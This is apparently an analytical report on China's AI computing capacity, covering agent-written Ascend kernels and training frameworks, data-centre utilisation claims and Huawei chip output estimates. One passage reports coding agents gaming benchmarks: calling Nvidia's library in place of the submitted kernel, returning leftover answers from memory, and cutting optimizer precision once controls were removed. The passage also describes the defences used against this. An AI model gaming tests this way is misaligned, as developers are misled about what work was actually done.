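4. If the results match, the test program times the kernel on a real chip and records which parts of the chip were busy.
5. The agent uses these measurements to choose its next change.

Good tests let an unreliable model succeed eventually. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, 20 attempts would include at least one success 88 per cent of the time. In practice a model often repeats the same mistake, so the error messages and measurements matter more than the number of attempts.

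Ascend kernels are also awkward to write because they come in two parts, as *SLAI T-Rex* explains. A program on the host CPU decides how to divide the data, and a program on the chip moves the data and does the arithmetic. The agent has to keep the two consistent.

### Writing new kernels

*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 285 kernel-writing tasks on each of three platforms. The models saw one example, a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, and got no feedback. With one attempt per task, the highest share of correct kernels any model achieved was 52.6 per cent on Nvidia's CUDA, 8.4 per cent on Google's TPUs and 2.5 per cent on Ascend. With five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4's result on Ascend rose only from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

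Most of the Ascend kernels did not compile. In about three quarters of these failures, the code used a name that does not exist in Huawei's library. For example, one model called a library function for softmax, a step in attention, but Huawei had never written one.

Language models learn programming largely from public code and documentation. These include many CUDA kernels, which models can adapt to new tasks, but little AscendC, Huawei's language for Ascend kernels, so their attempts at it are guesses. The TPU result supports this explanation, since Google's platform is mature but has few public kernels. A second experiment supports it too. Wen, Liu and their colleagues replaced the addition example with one from the same category as the task, and GPT-4o's success rate on matrix multiplication for Ascend rose from zero to 35.3 per cent. One example can't make a model much better at reasoning,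 so it must have lacked information about the platform. At this stage AI was probably widening Nvidia's lead, because a programmer with an AI assistant got far more help with CUDA than with Huawei's tools.

*AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, January 2026) uses a small intermediate language to get around the shortage of examples. The language hides details such as how data must line up in memory, but the model still has to decide how to divide the work among cores and when to copy data in, compute and copy the results out. Human experts wrote examples for each category of kernel. After writing a program in the intermediate language, the model translates it into AscendC in up to four passes, compiling the code and correcting any errors after each one.

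This approach produced correct code for 47 of 52 kernels, or 90.4 per cent, compared with 13.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote AscendC directly. Of the 52 kernels, 46.2 per cent ran at least as fast as PyTorch's default execution, which runs operations one by one. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because merging several operations into one kernel can be enough. The test also left out matrix multiplication and convolution, which account for most of the arithmetic in many models. All five kernels that sum or otherwise condense a table of numbers were correct, but none reached 80 per cent of PyTorch's speed.

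The method produced two kernels for mHC, a way of connecting a model's layers that DeepSeek had recently proposed. Both were correct at the first attempt and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch. An experienced developer working with a language model then raised these speeds to 15.9 and 7.2 times that of PyTorch within a day. An agent that provides a good first draft could therefore save experts a great deal of time even if it does not replace them.

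### Measuring kernels against the chip's limit

*CANN Bench*, which Huawei published in July 2026, sets a harder standard than PyTorch's speed. It compares each kernel with the shortest time the chip could possibly take. Huawei's researchers divide the work for each of the chip's six kinds of unit by that unit's peak rate. They assume that all six can work at once, so the unit with the most to do sets the time, and then look for the arrangement of the work that makes this time as short as possible. The score for speed is:

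**speed score = (baseline time − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]**

The baseline is the time Huawei's existing software takes. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 40 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 70 scores 60 / 90, or 0.67.

Each operation is marked out of 100, with 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and 50 for speed. A kernel that is always correct and as fast as Huawei's own therefore gets 75. *CANN Bench* gives no results for any model, but Huawei later tested its own agent on the 53 operations.

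*CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent passed all 1,060 public test cases and 98.28 per cent of 4,240 hidden ones on the newer Ascend 950PR. Its kernels were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline, and its mean mark was 78.63. If the July weights still applied, that mark implies an average speed score a little below 0.6, which would mean the agent had closed somewhat more than a quarter of the gap between Huawei's existing software and the chip's limit. These are aggregated results, so a single attempt would probably do worse.

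The models themselves improved less than the rise from 2.5 to 98 per cent suggests. The 2025 models worked from one example, whereas Huawei's agent can use compiler feedback, more than 30 specialized tools and a shared collection of lessons from earlier runs. Pan and colleagues still consider current models weaker at AscendC than at GPU kernels. In AgenticCANN, an earlier system they describe, written guidance about Ascend raised the success rate on simple kernels from 57 to 86 per cent. The models apparently still have much of this weakness, but developers can now compensate by supplying the missing knowledge. Huawei has released its agent as open source, so other companies do not have to collect that knowledge again.

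### Speeding up kernels that already work

The T-Rex engineers already had correct kernels for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and wanted faster ones. Their agent, AuraKernel, begins with a mathematical solver that chooses how to divide the data into tiles. This step alone cut the time for a matrix multiplication by 6.55 per cent. The agent then edits the code and keeps a new version only if it is correct and at least 2 per cent faster, a margin that allows for slight variation in timings between runs. When a series of changes stops helping, the agent returns to an earlier version and tries different changes.

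In sparse attention, for example, AuraKernel found that the original kernel kept fetching the same blocks of data, because it handled tokens one at a time and neighbouring tokens needed almost identical earlier data. AuraKernel's version processed several tokens together, which contributed to the backward-pass speedup described earlier and helped make the forward pass up to 1.23 times faster.

The average speedup on 14 simpler kernels was 2.06 times, and the largest was 11.9 times, on a kernel that had been processing its data in a slow loop that left the chip's vector units mostly idle. Kernels that were already close to the limit of memory bandwidth improved by only a few per cent. Agents should therefore help a young platform more than a mature one, because young software contains more of this obvious waste.

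The engineers also found that fixed collections of optimization advice could narrow AuraKernel's search, so they let it build its own notes from tests on the chip. The apparent conflict with the AgenticCANN result reflects a difference in tasks. An agent writing a kernel from scratch needs to know the platform's rules, while one improving a working kernel can learn a lot from the existing code.

The same institute's *AscendGYM* (2026), released in November, suggests that large speedups are hard to get across many kernels. It measures how much agents can speed up Ascend kernels that already work, using input sizes from real jobs. On the 17 easiest tasks, about 70 per cent of the combinations of model and agent software averaged less than a 1.2-fold speedup, though some of the original kernels may have had little room for improvement. The effect on a whole model is smaller. One of the kernels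 takes 8.77 per cent of the computing time in a small Qwen model, so making it 1.2 times faster would cut the model's total computing time by about 1.5 per cent.

### ForgeTrain

*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents write whole training frameworks, the software that runs a training job from loading the data to updating the weights. Most developers use a general framework, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM or Huawei's MindSpeed, which has to support many models and ways of dividing the work. This flexibility makes training somewhat slower. In Megatron-LM, one of the multiplications in attention passes through seven layers of Python code before it reaches the kernel. ForgeTrain's agent starts from an empty folder and writes a framework for one model on one kind of chip.

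The agent first runs a trusted framework and records its intermediate results. For the smallest Ascend model, these are 365 tables of numbers, 128 from the forward pass and 237 from the backward pass. The new framework must reproduce every number bit for bit. Engineers who port software usually accept small rounding differences, which can mask bugs. Requiring an exact match exposes any error as a mismatch in a particular table, so the agent knows where to look.

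Requiring an exact match also rules out many ways of saving time, such as adding numbers in a different order. One exact version on eight H100s ran at about 80 per cent of Megatron-LM's speed. The second stage relaxes the rule, so the agent may merge operations, reorder additions and overlap communication with computation, as long as the model's error falls along the same curve as before, within the normal variation between runs. Test programs check each change in a real training run and undo it if it fails. The agent also uses a file of past experience to identify changes worth pursuing even though their first steps make the program slower.

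All seven resulting frameworks were faster than the ones they replaced. In the table, M and B in model names stand for millions and billions of weights.

| Chip | Model | MFU before | MFU after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | MiniCPM5 130M | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| Ascend 910 | MiniCPM5 1B | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| H100 | MiniCPM5 1B | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| H100 | MiniCPM4 0.5B | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
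| H100 | Qwen3 0.6B | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| H100 | MiniCPM4 8B | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
| H100 | MiniCPM5 16B (3B active) | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |

Both Ascend results in the table come from just two devices. In longer training runs, the gains on Ascend were smaller. The 130M model reached an MFU of 24.9 per cent, against 23.0 for PyTorch, a gain of 8 per cent. The 1B model, on 32 devices, reached 37.0 per cent, against 33.6 for MindSpeed, a gain of 10 per cent. A 10 per cent gain is still useful, because it gives a company with 10,000 chips as much extra computing as 1,000 more chips would.

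The new software, ForgeTrain, trained the 1B model about as well as the old software, MindSpeed. After 48,000 steps the two versions of the model had almost identical errors, 1.3227 and 1.3226. Average scores on eight tests were 38.2 for ForgeTrain's version and 38.9 for MindSpeed's. ForgeTrain's version scored more than four points lower on two of the tests and 3.5 points higher on another, but one pair of runs is too few to tell whether these differences were due to chance.

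He and colleagues count the arithmetic of attention, which the usual rule leaves out, so their MFU figures are not comparable with the 18 per cent estimated for LongCat-2.0. They say they used the same count for the old and new frameworks, but add in an appendix that they have not verified this for MindSpeed. If MindSpeed's figure left out attention's comparisons between tokens, which make up about 15 per cent of the 1B model's arithmetic, its true MFU in the short test would be about 47 per cent and ForgeTrain's gain would disappear.

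### Whether AI removes CUDA's advantage

*Closed in Code*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, makes the optimistic case that if AI can do the many years of engineering work behind Nvidia's software lead, China can catch up about as fast as it can design and run the tests.

The best support for this comes from MiniCPM5 1B, the one model that ForgeTrain tried on both kinds of chip. Its MFU on Ascend was 83 per cent of its MFU on the H100 with the standard frameworks, and 91 per cent with the AI-written ones. If the MindSpeed figure is right, the agents roughly halved the gap, even though they also improved the Nvidia software.

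But Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1,600 times as many weights as that model, and He and colleagues say that their method has yet to be shown on larger models. The method also relies on cheap trials. An agent can test dozens of changes on two devices, but some faults appear only on a very large cluster, where each trial is expensive. Much of the work, however, does not depend on the size of the cluster. AuraKernel improved kernels for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and a faster attention kernel helps each chip in a run of any size. Agents are therefore likely to relieve the shortage of kernel writers well before they can take over debugging huge clusters.

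Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. *CANN Bench* describes cases from KernelBench, a benchmark for Nvidia chips, in which the submitted code called Nvidia's own library instead of the new kernel. Other kernels computed nothing and returned correct answers left over in memory. When He and colleagues removed ForgeTrain's controls, the agent sped up training in a way that could have harmed the model. It cut the precision of the optimizer, which updates the weights, from 32 bits to 16.

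Developers have good defences against the cruder forms of cheating. *CANN Bench* uses hidden test cases, runs each operation in a fresh process and gives no credit for speed unless it can trace the work to the submitted kernel. ForgeTrain keeps its tests where the coding agent can't edit them, and a second agent looks for cheating. A long training run also exposes fake kernels, because they would soon ruin the model. A small numerical error could still get through, so speedups from tests without such controls deserve little trust.

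Nvidia's users can run the same tools. The 17.7 per cent gain on the H100 was for a mixture-of-experts model, the design that many leading labs now use. For another model, an agent wrote an attention kernel for the H100 whose backward pass was 5.6 per cent faster than that of FlashAttention-4, a highly tuned rival. Supporters of the optimistic view can answer that Nvidia's software has less waste left to remove, which fits the smaller gains on most H100 models. If agents eventually bring both platforms close to their limits, the software gap will shrink even though both sides have the same tools. The much larger difference in hardware will remain. AI-written software could therefore make chip counts a more accurate measure of usable capability, but Chinese chips would still be as scarce as before.

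ForgeTrain also loses some of the benefit of widely shared software because it uses a separate framework for each combination of model and chip, so a repair to one does not fix the others. An agent might make each repair cheaply, but He and colleagues have not tested how well their frameworks hold up over time.

Access to the best coding models may be uneven too. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, wrote the H100 frameworks in the table, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the one for the 1B model's long run on Ascend. A Chinese lab could lose access to such models if Anthropic or the US government cut it off. However, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote the framework that took the 130M model through its whole training process on Ascend, 8 per cent faster than PyTorch. That was the smallest model, so it is weak evidence that Chinese coding models could handle a much harder job. A lab that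 lost access to Claude would still have the software Claude had already written, and could share it with others.

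## Surveys of how much installed capacity is used

Since 2024, news reports have described many of China's new AI data centres as nearly empty, usually citing either a utilisation rate of 20 to 30 per cent or a claim that up to 80 per cent of new capacity is idle. Both figures come from second-hand or unnamed sources, and the reports do not make clear exactly what the figures measure. If either figure applied to all of China's accelerators, low occupancy would reduce usable compute by more than the software losses in the *SLAI T-Rex* test.

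### Where the two figures come from

The 20 to 30 per cent utilisation figure appeared in a July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025). It was an estimate from four unnamed sources for computing centres that local governments had backed during a three-year building boom. Reuters does not say whether they meant racks, chips or hours. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, applies the same range to some data centres in western China. This is probably the same estimate, which was about a year old by then.

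The 80 per cent figure became widely known through Caiwei Chen's investigation for MIT Technology Review in March 2025. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), Chen cited Chinese news outlets that had reported up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. Other sites then strengthened the claim. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* dropped "up to" from its subheading. Zuhair's *Has the AI Data Center Bubble Popped in China?* also dropped "new", stating that 80 per cent of China's AI computing resources were reportedly idle. If new centres made up a third of the total, the original claim would mean at most 27 per cent of all capacity was idle.

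New data centres also take time to fill. Sean (2026) reports in *GDS Q3 2026* that halls built by GDS, a large Chinese data-centre landlord, take 12 months to fill. A hall that fills steadily over a year is 80 per cent empty ten weeks after it opens. If a country's capacity doubled every year and each hall filled at that pace, about 28 per cent of the total would be empty at any time, even though every hall eventually filled. At 20 per cent annual growth, the empty share would be about 9 per cent.

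A third figure, below 5 per cent, measures how much companies used the CPUs in their own private servers, so it has little to do with AI chips. *Tech war*, an October 2024 South China Morning Post report by Che, takes the figure from a study by the State Information Centre, a government research body.

### What a utilisation rate can measure

Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, argued in November 2026 that operators should report three separate rates: the share of equipment installed in racks, the share allocated to customers and the share doing productive work (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is separate from all three.

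Suppose a centre has room for 10,000 accelerators. It has installed 8,000 and rented out 4,000, and on average 2,400 have a job running. Ignoring failures, the results could look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Space filled with chips | 80% |
| Installed chips rented out | 50% |
| Installed chip-hours with a job running | 30% |
| MFU while jobs run | 40% |
| Share of installed peak throughput delivered | 12% |

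The owner could truthfully call any of these the centre's utilisation. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, describes an MFU of 40 to 50 per cent as fairly good. A reader who mistook that for occupancy would think at least half the chips in a full cluster were idle. An analyst could make the opposite mistake by multiplying a utilisation rate by MFU when the rate already includes it.

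Empty floor space doesn't make a chip count misleading, because it contains no chips. Sean reports that VNET, another Chinese landlord, has 330 megawatts of capacity not yet in use. That is a problem for VNET's investors, but it isn't evidence of how busy China's existing accelerators are.

### Why the centres stood idle

Most accounts give overbuilding as the main reason for unused capacity. Reuters found in government procurement documents that state investment in these data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had expected state bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power, and often built without checking demand. Local officials also had other reasons to build. Graylin and colleagues write that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation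 and social stability. A data centre can help with several of these before it has any customers.

Demand for training then shrank. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* cites a Chinese newspaper's finding that only 10 per cent of the 144 companies that registered large language models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Most Chinese AI companies had turned to adapting existing models, usually DeepSeek's. Local governments cancelled projects too. Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

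Many centres were also in the wrong place. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing encouraged companies to build in the west, where electricity is cheap, and serve customers on the east coast. The Strategist blames a shortage of fibre-optic cable, skilled workers and local customers for the empty sites. Irene and Nick argue in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that China is now backtracking on the programme.

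Signal delay is a weaker explanation than it first seems. The programme aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds, and the project manager told Reuters that many western facilities had missed this target. CAICT writes that connections between the programme's main hubs had largely met it by early 2025, which may be true even if many individual sites missed it. Reuters gives financial trading as an example of work that needs such speed, but users of DeepSeek's Ascend service already wait a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token, so another 20 would hardly matter to them. The cost of moving large amounts of data is probably a bigger obstacle.

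Many local centres are too small to pre-train large models. CAICT puts them in the 100-petaflop class (about 100,000 trillion operations per second), which is the rated performance of roughly 100 H100s or 270 Ascend 910Bs. Such a centre can serve models or fine-tune fairly small ones, but CAICT says that pre-training a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. A lab that needs one large cluster can't use a hundred small centres in different provinces instead.

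Software problems also kept some tenants away. Che reports that the authorities tacitly told many government-backed projects to favour domestic chips, which experts considered harder to set up, especially in large clusters that mix brands. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted a foreign model needed Nvidia hardware. Some operators also lacked the skills to help tenants. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites Chinese media reports that data-centre companies could not carry out complex AI work.

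### How much of the idleness software explains

None of these accounts estimates what percentage of unused capacity is due to software. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) addresses the question most directly, attributing underused lower- and mid-tier capacity to incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling. Weighting these three causes equally would attribute a third of the underuse to software. That is probably too high for the centres in the 2025 reports, because Reuters mentions differences between chips only as an obstacle to pooling capacity, and most other accounts emphasize location and weak demand. A range of 10 to 20 per cent seems more plausible, but it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

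Even if software accounts for only a small share of idle capacity, improving it could matter when occupancy is low. If a group of centres has an occupancy of 25 per cent and software accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of the idle capacity, better software could raise occupancy to between 32.5 and 40 per cent, providing 30 to 60 per cent more usable compute. If software accounted for a third of the idle capacity, better software would double occupancy. But a chip can be idle for several reasons at once. For example, an Ascend server in a remote province with no customers would probably stay idle even if it ran every CUDA program perfectly.

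CAICT describes a small centre in Lichuan, a mountainous county-level city in central China, that passed an 80 per cent "fill rate" within three months of opening. The operator offered models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company iFlytek, so customers did not have to install their own. CAICT also reports usage above 80 per cent at a centre in Ningbo, on the east coast. CAICT chose both centres as success stories and does not define either rate. Still, the Lichuan case suggests that a small centre far from the big cities can find users if it provides working software along with the chips.

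### Plans to pool unused capacity

China's central government responded by restricting new projects and trying to connect the existing ones. In early 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide review and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. According to Reuters, the agency also planned to require new projects to have a signed customer and a minimum utilisation rate.

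Accounts of the official 60 per cent target differ. Sixth Tone describes it as a goal to bring at least 60 per cent of data centres online, while The Strategist describes it as a minimum utilisation rate for every centre. A centre could be online and still fall short of that rate. The Strategist's version fits better with a related rule that bars new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50 per cent.

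In May 2025 China's industry ministry published a plan for a national computing network. The plan called for common standards, identification systems and connection rules by 2026, according to *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025). Reuters found that the ministry was also working with the country's three state telecoms companies on a platform to sell spare capacity. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, presented a target of standardizing connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

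In such a network, each centre reports which chips it has and when they are free. A customer states what a job needs, and a scheduler finds a suitable centre, sends the program and data there, starts the job and returns the results. Chen said that customers would not need to know which chips they were using.

A single national pool of chips is realistic if the customer is buying answers from a standard model. The operator can keep one version of the model for Nvidia chips and another for Ascend, and send each request to whichever chips are free. But if the customer brings CUDA code, the scheduler can't send it to an Ascend centre until someone ports it. The national pool then splits into smaller pools, one for each compatible family of chips, and a customer can be left waiting for one pool while chips in another sit idle.

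Distance is easier to overcome, at least with good cables. CAICT reports that the telecoms company China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at more than 95 per cent of the effective speed of a single cluster. The test did not address mixing different types of chip. Poor connections are still a serious handicap. The weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model take up 1.6 terabytes in an 8-bit format. Sending them takes about half a minute at 400 gigabits per second, but more than three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

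Early city platforms have attracted capacity more easily than customers. CAICT writes that one in Wuxi, in eastern China, had brought together 20 centres with a total of 3,555 petaflops, equal on paper to about 3,600 H100s. It had served 17 companies and sold 23.99 million yuan of computing power. TechSpot reports that the price of an H100 on the Chinese black market peaked at 200,000 yuan. At that price, the platform's sales would have bought about 120 of them. The centres may also have had customers outside the platform, so these figures do not measure their occupancy.

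### Surplus and shortage in late 2026

The surplus remains, but demand has grown very quickly. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre facilities and counted over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, which makes any national utilisation rate suspect. Readers commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk cite an average of 32 per cent without defining it.

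Everlyn and colleagues use the industry's history to explain why empty space coexists with scarce AI capacity. Chinese landlords first built for many small tenants, but AI companies want very large sites. Older halls may also lack the power or cooling that accelerators need, since AI data centres can use four times as much energy as traditional ones, according to Data Center Knowledge.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. GDS and VNET signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts of large-scale capacity in the first half of the year. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all delivered data-centre capacity in China, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Companies that are still expanding therefore hold much of the country's computing, so 20 to 30 per cent is unlikely to be a good estimate of utilisation across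 the national fleet.

Suppose a fifth of China's accelerators are in struggling local centres with 25 per cent occupancy and the rest are in centres with 80 per cent occupancy. National occupancy would be 69 per cent. If half were in struggling centres, it would be about 53 per cent. Applying the 25 per cent figure to every chip would underestimate usable compute by a factor of more than two in either case.

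Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said in November 2026 that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply, and that computing rental had risen 62 per cent in the first quarter from a year earlier. Yicai Global does not specify whether the rise was in price or volume, but Xie went on to discuss rental's share of total supply, which suggests volume. Xie's company sells cloud services, so Xie is not a neutral source, but Liang also describes shortages of advanced capacity as token use rises.

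Chinese labs still want more high-end chips, but Graylin thinks they have learned to manage the scarcity and that it is no longer a crisis. Some find capacity abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. That implies about two gigawatts now, in addition to the hundreds of thousands of GPUs these companies rent from Western clouds. Some of this overseas capacity probably serves foreign customers, since Graylin says a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from outside China.

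A lab can be short of compute even while chips elsewhere are idle, because the idle chips are too old, too scattered or too hard to program for its work. Zheng also says that capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others, with no off-peak prices to spread demand. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 chips at its busiest hour but only 500 on average. Its operator would report 50 per cent occupancy, but giving up any chips would slow the service at the peak.

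Heavy use also doesn't always produce customers who can pay for idle centres. Graylin found that text chatbots earn little in China, so their developers may be reluctant to rent expensive or inconvenient capacity even as traffic grows. DeepSeek's reported order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs shows that a large buyer with good engineers will take new domestic chips in bulk. Idle older centres are therefore hard to treat as proof that Chinese companies can't use Chinese chips.

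### American comparisons

The usual figures for American data centres, which make them look much fuller than China's, measure how much rental capacity is leased rather than how much is used. *“Experts” wrong again*, a commentary by kdwalmsley sympathetic to China's build-out, cites the property company CBRE for a vacancy rate of 6.7 per cent worldwide and 1 per cent in Atlanta. A hall counts as occupied once a tenant has leased it, even if the tenant's chips are waiting for electricity or for work. The Chinese equivalent would be the vacancy rate at landlords such as GDS and VNET, not the 20 to 30 per cent that Reuters' sources gave.

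After the internet boom of the late 1990s, as much as 85 to 95 per cent of newly laid fibre-optic cable in the United States went unused by some estimates, according to Sixth Tone. Cheap fibre later helped Google and Netflix grow, and Sixth Tone suggests that China's idle data centres could be useful in the same way. Their buildings and power connections might be, but their chips are less likely to be, because fibre stays useful for decades while an accelerator can fall far behind newer models within a few years.

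Reflection's training run on Nvidia GB300s is a better guide to a busy American cluster. The company had work for every chip, but the job used only about 13 per cent of their peak throughput. Comparing that figure with the 20 to 30 per cent reported for China's local centres would wrongly suggest that Reflection's cluster had more idle chips.

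## Production estimates and the size of the chip shortage

Some older Chinese data centres have chips to spare, but domestic chipmakers can't supply nearly as many new accelerators as Chinese companies want. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million, or 26 times as many. Weaker software widens that gap, but by less than a factor of two in most available comparisons.

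### Prices and orders

Chinese AI chip prices rose sharply in 2026. If software were the tighter limit, Huawei should have had trouble selling its chips. In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported increases at Huawei, Cambricon and other companies. Huawei's quoted price for an Ascend 950DT card passed 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Older products became more expensive too. A 910C board costs more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

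Chipmakers were passing on the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the prices alone don't prove that demand was strong, but customers kept ordering. ByteDance already bought more AI chips from Huawei than from anyone else, and between June and September its expected purchases from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, doubled to 100,000 chips. Iluvatar also gave ByteDance some GPUs it had meant to use itself. ByteDance was evidently willing to support another software platform to get more chips.

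Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. It has also told some clients to find their own memory, according to a report in The Information that Stan (2026) describes in *HBM smuggling*. Government pressure to buy domestic chips accounts for some of this demand. Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with a large stock of new Ascends that nobody can use.

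### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

An accelerator needs both a processor and memory, so the scarcer part limits how many Huawei can finish. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output from its memory supply, one source at a time.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
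| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The last column uses the chips' rated speeds, and its total is close to Epoch AI's own 880,000. Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents come from 5.9 million chips, so the average Nvidia chip counts as 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip as 0.6. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

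The estimate for the 910C depends on how much stockpiled foreign memory remains. Chinese companies collected about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 166 million gigabytes, and subtracts 122 million gigabytes for the chips Huawei had already made, including those lost to packaging faults. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910C chips if each uses 128 gigabytes and one in five fails in packaging. The use of smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

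Small changes to these assumptions greatly affect the remainder. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, the 280,000 would fall to 150,000. The smuggling figure is even less certain, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

Reports from the autumn also cast some doubt on the 240,000 chips with domestic HBM. Reuters (2026) reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* that in late October CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was only preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that a month later no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. Removing those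 240,000 chips would change the total little, because half of Huawei's expected units use no HBM. The ratio between Nvidia and Huawei would rise from 26 to about 30.

### Why memory is the tightest input

HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack of memory chips. If a stack has eight layers and each has a 96 per cent chance of being good, about 72 per cent of stacks will work. If the chance per layer falls to 84 per cent, about 25 per cent will. Reuters' sources reported similar yields for HBM3E, with CXMT at 20 to 30 per cent and SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, at around 70 per cent. One of them said CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

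Huawei can get processors much more easily than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that a third of the advanced capacity that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have in 2026 could produce millions of Ascend processors. They expected domestic HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that year, but thought Huawei could make more than five million if memory were no constraint. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to foreign chip factories or lithography tools, which fits this view.

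Huawei has partly got around the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but lower bandwidth matters less for processing prompts than for generating replies. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models and large inference services, and they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure is higher largely because Huawei chose a design that Patel and colleagues had ruled out.

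Huawei can't repeat all of its 2026 output in later years because about two fifths of that year's H100-equivalents use stockpiled foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out before 2027. Most of the stockpile came from Samsung, which sent China seven million stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US controls, according to Patel and colleagues.

### From scarce memory to slower chips

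Epoch AI expects domestic HBM production to grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also improving faster than Huawei's. To separate the two effects, it leaves out smuggled and stockpiled memory, as well as the 950PR, and splits the remaining gap into two factors:

**production gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM**

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from domestic suppliers, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so the gap in total computing power is nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 and the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9, for a total gap of about 100 to one. On a logarithmic scale, memory accounts for about 80 per cent of the gap in 2026 but only half in 2028.

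Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, can fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC. Huawei can compensate by making its processors larger or putting more of them in each package, but a larger processor is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre processor would have a yield of 12 per cent. Huawei has already reduced its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably for this reason.

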